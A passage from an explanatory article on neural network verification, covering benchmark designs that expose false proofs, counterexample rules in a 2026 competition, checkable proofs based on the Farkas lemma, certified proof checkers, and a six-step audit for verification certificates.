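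The competitions have adopted this idea. Kaulen and colleagues state that every SoundnessBench property in the 2025 edition was false, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. However, developers then know the answers, which Zhou and colleagues had tried to prevent by mixing in ordinary instances. Another benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* turns 100 logic formulas into networks. Only half of the formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false counterexamples.

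The 2026 organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed version of the software that runs the networks computes the output. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Under earlier rules, a proof and a counterexample could both be accepted for the same property, because the tolerance effectively changed the property being checked.

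### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists normally depends on the whole verifier being correct. Some verifiers therefore output a proof that a simpler program can check.

Suppose the claim is that f, the network from the solver example, never reaches 0.6. The proof uses the earlier split on the second node:

- If the node is active, then x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 0.5 − x. An output of 0.6 or more would need x ≤ −0.1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible.
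- If it is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and f(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1). An output of 0.6 or more would need x ≥ 0.2, which leads to 0 ≤ −0.2.

By the Farkas lemma, any set of linear inequalities without a solution can be combined, using nonnegative multipliers, into a false statement. The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover every case, that each derived bound follows from a permitted rule, and that the multipliers produce this contradiction.

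*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this approach. If a numerical error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails in one of the final cases and the user gets a warning. The drawback is that a proof may need exponentially many cases.

The checker must itself be reliable. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) that the floating-point precision of Marabou's original C++ checker was in doubt. They rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematical results it relies on, including the Farkas lemma. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), had already replaced floating-point numbers with arbitrary-precision ones, which made checking slower.

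*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifying a small proof checker is a practical substitute for verifying a large, speed-optimised verifier. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, but its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal. A checked proof applies to the network and property as the verifier encoded them, so checking it won't reveal a wrong model file or missing preprocessing.

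### A short audit

The following steps catch many of these errors without requiring access to the verifier's code:

1. **Keep a record.** Save the exact model file with a checksum, the input set in the units of the original data, the preprocessing and the property. Also record software versions, hardware, number formats, batch size, solver tolerances and the list of cells.
2. **Try to refute the range.** Run the deployed program on random inputs, cell corners and inputs found by an attack. An output outside the range, beyond any stated rounding allowance, refutes the certificate for that program. Finding none does not confirm it. SobolBox, a sampling tool in the 2026 competition, reported 204 properties as proved, but its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".
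3. **Ask a question with a known answer.** If one run of f gave 0.5, ask the verifier to prove that the output stays below 0.49. A claimed proof reveals a fault.
4. **Recompute the deciding bound.** Use the dual solution and outward rounding, and compare the remaining margin with the deployed network's possible rounding error.
5. **Run a second verifier with separate code.** SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so agreement between them could come from a shared mistake. If two verifiers disagree, run any counterexample through the deployed program.
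6. **Repeat the audit after changes.** New weights, a different number format or even a different batch size can make an old certificate inapplicable.
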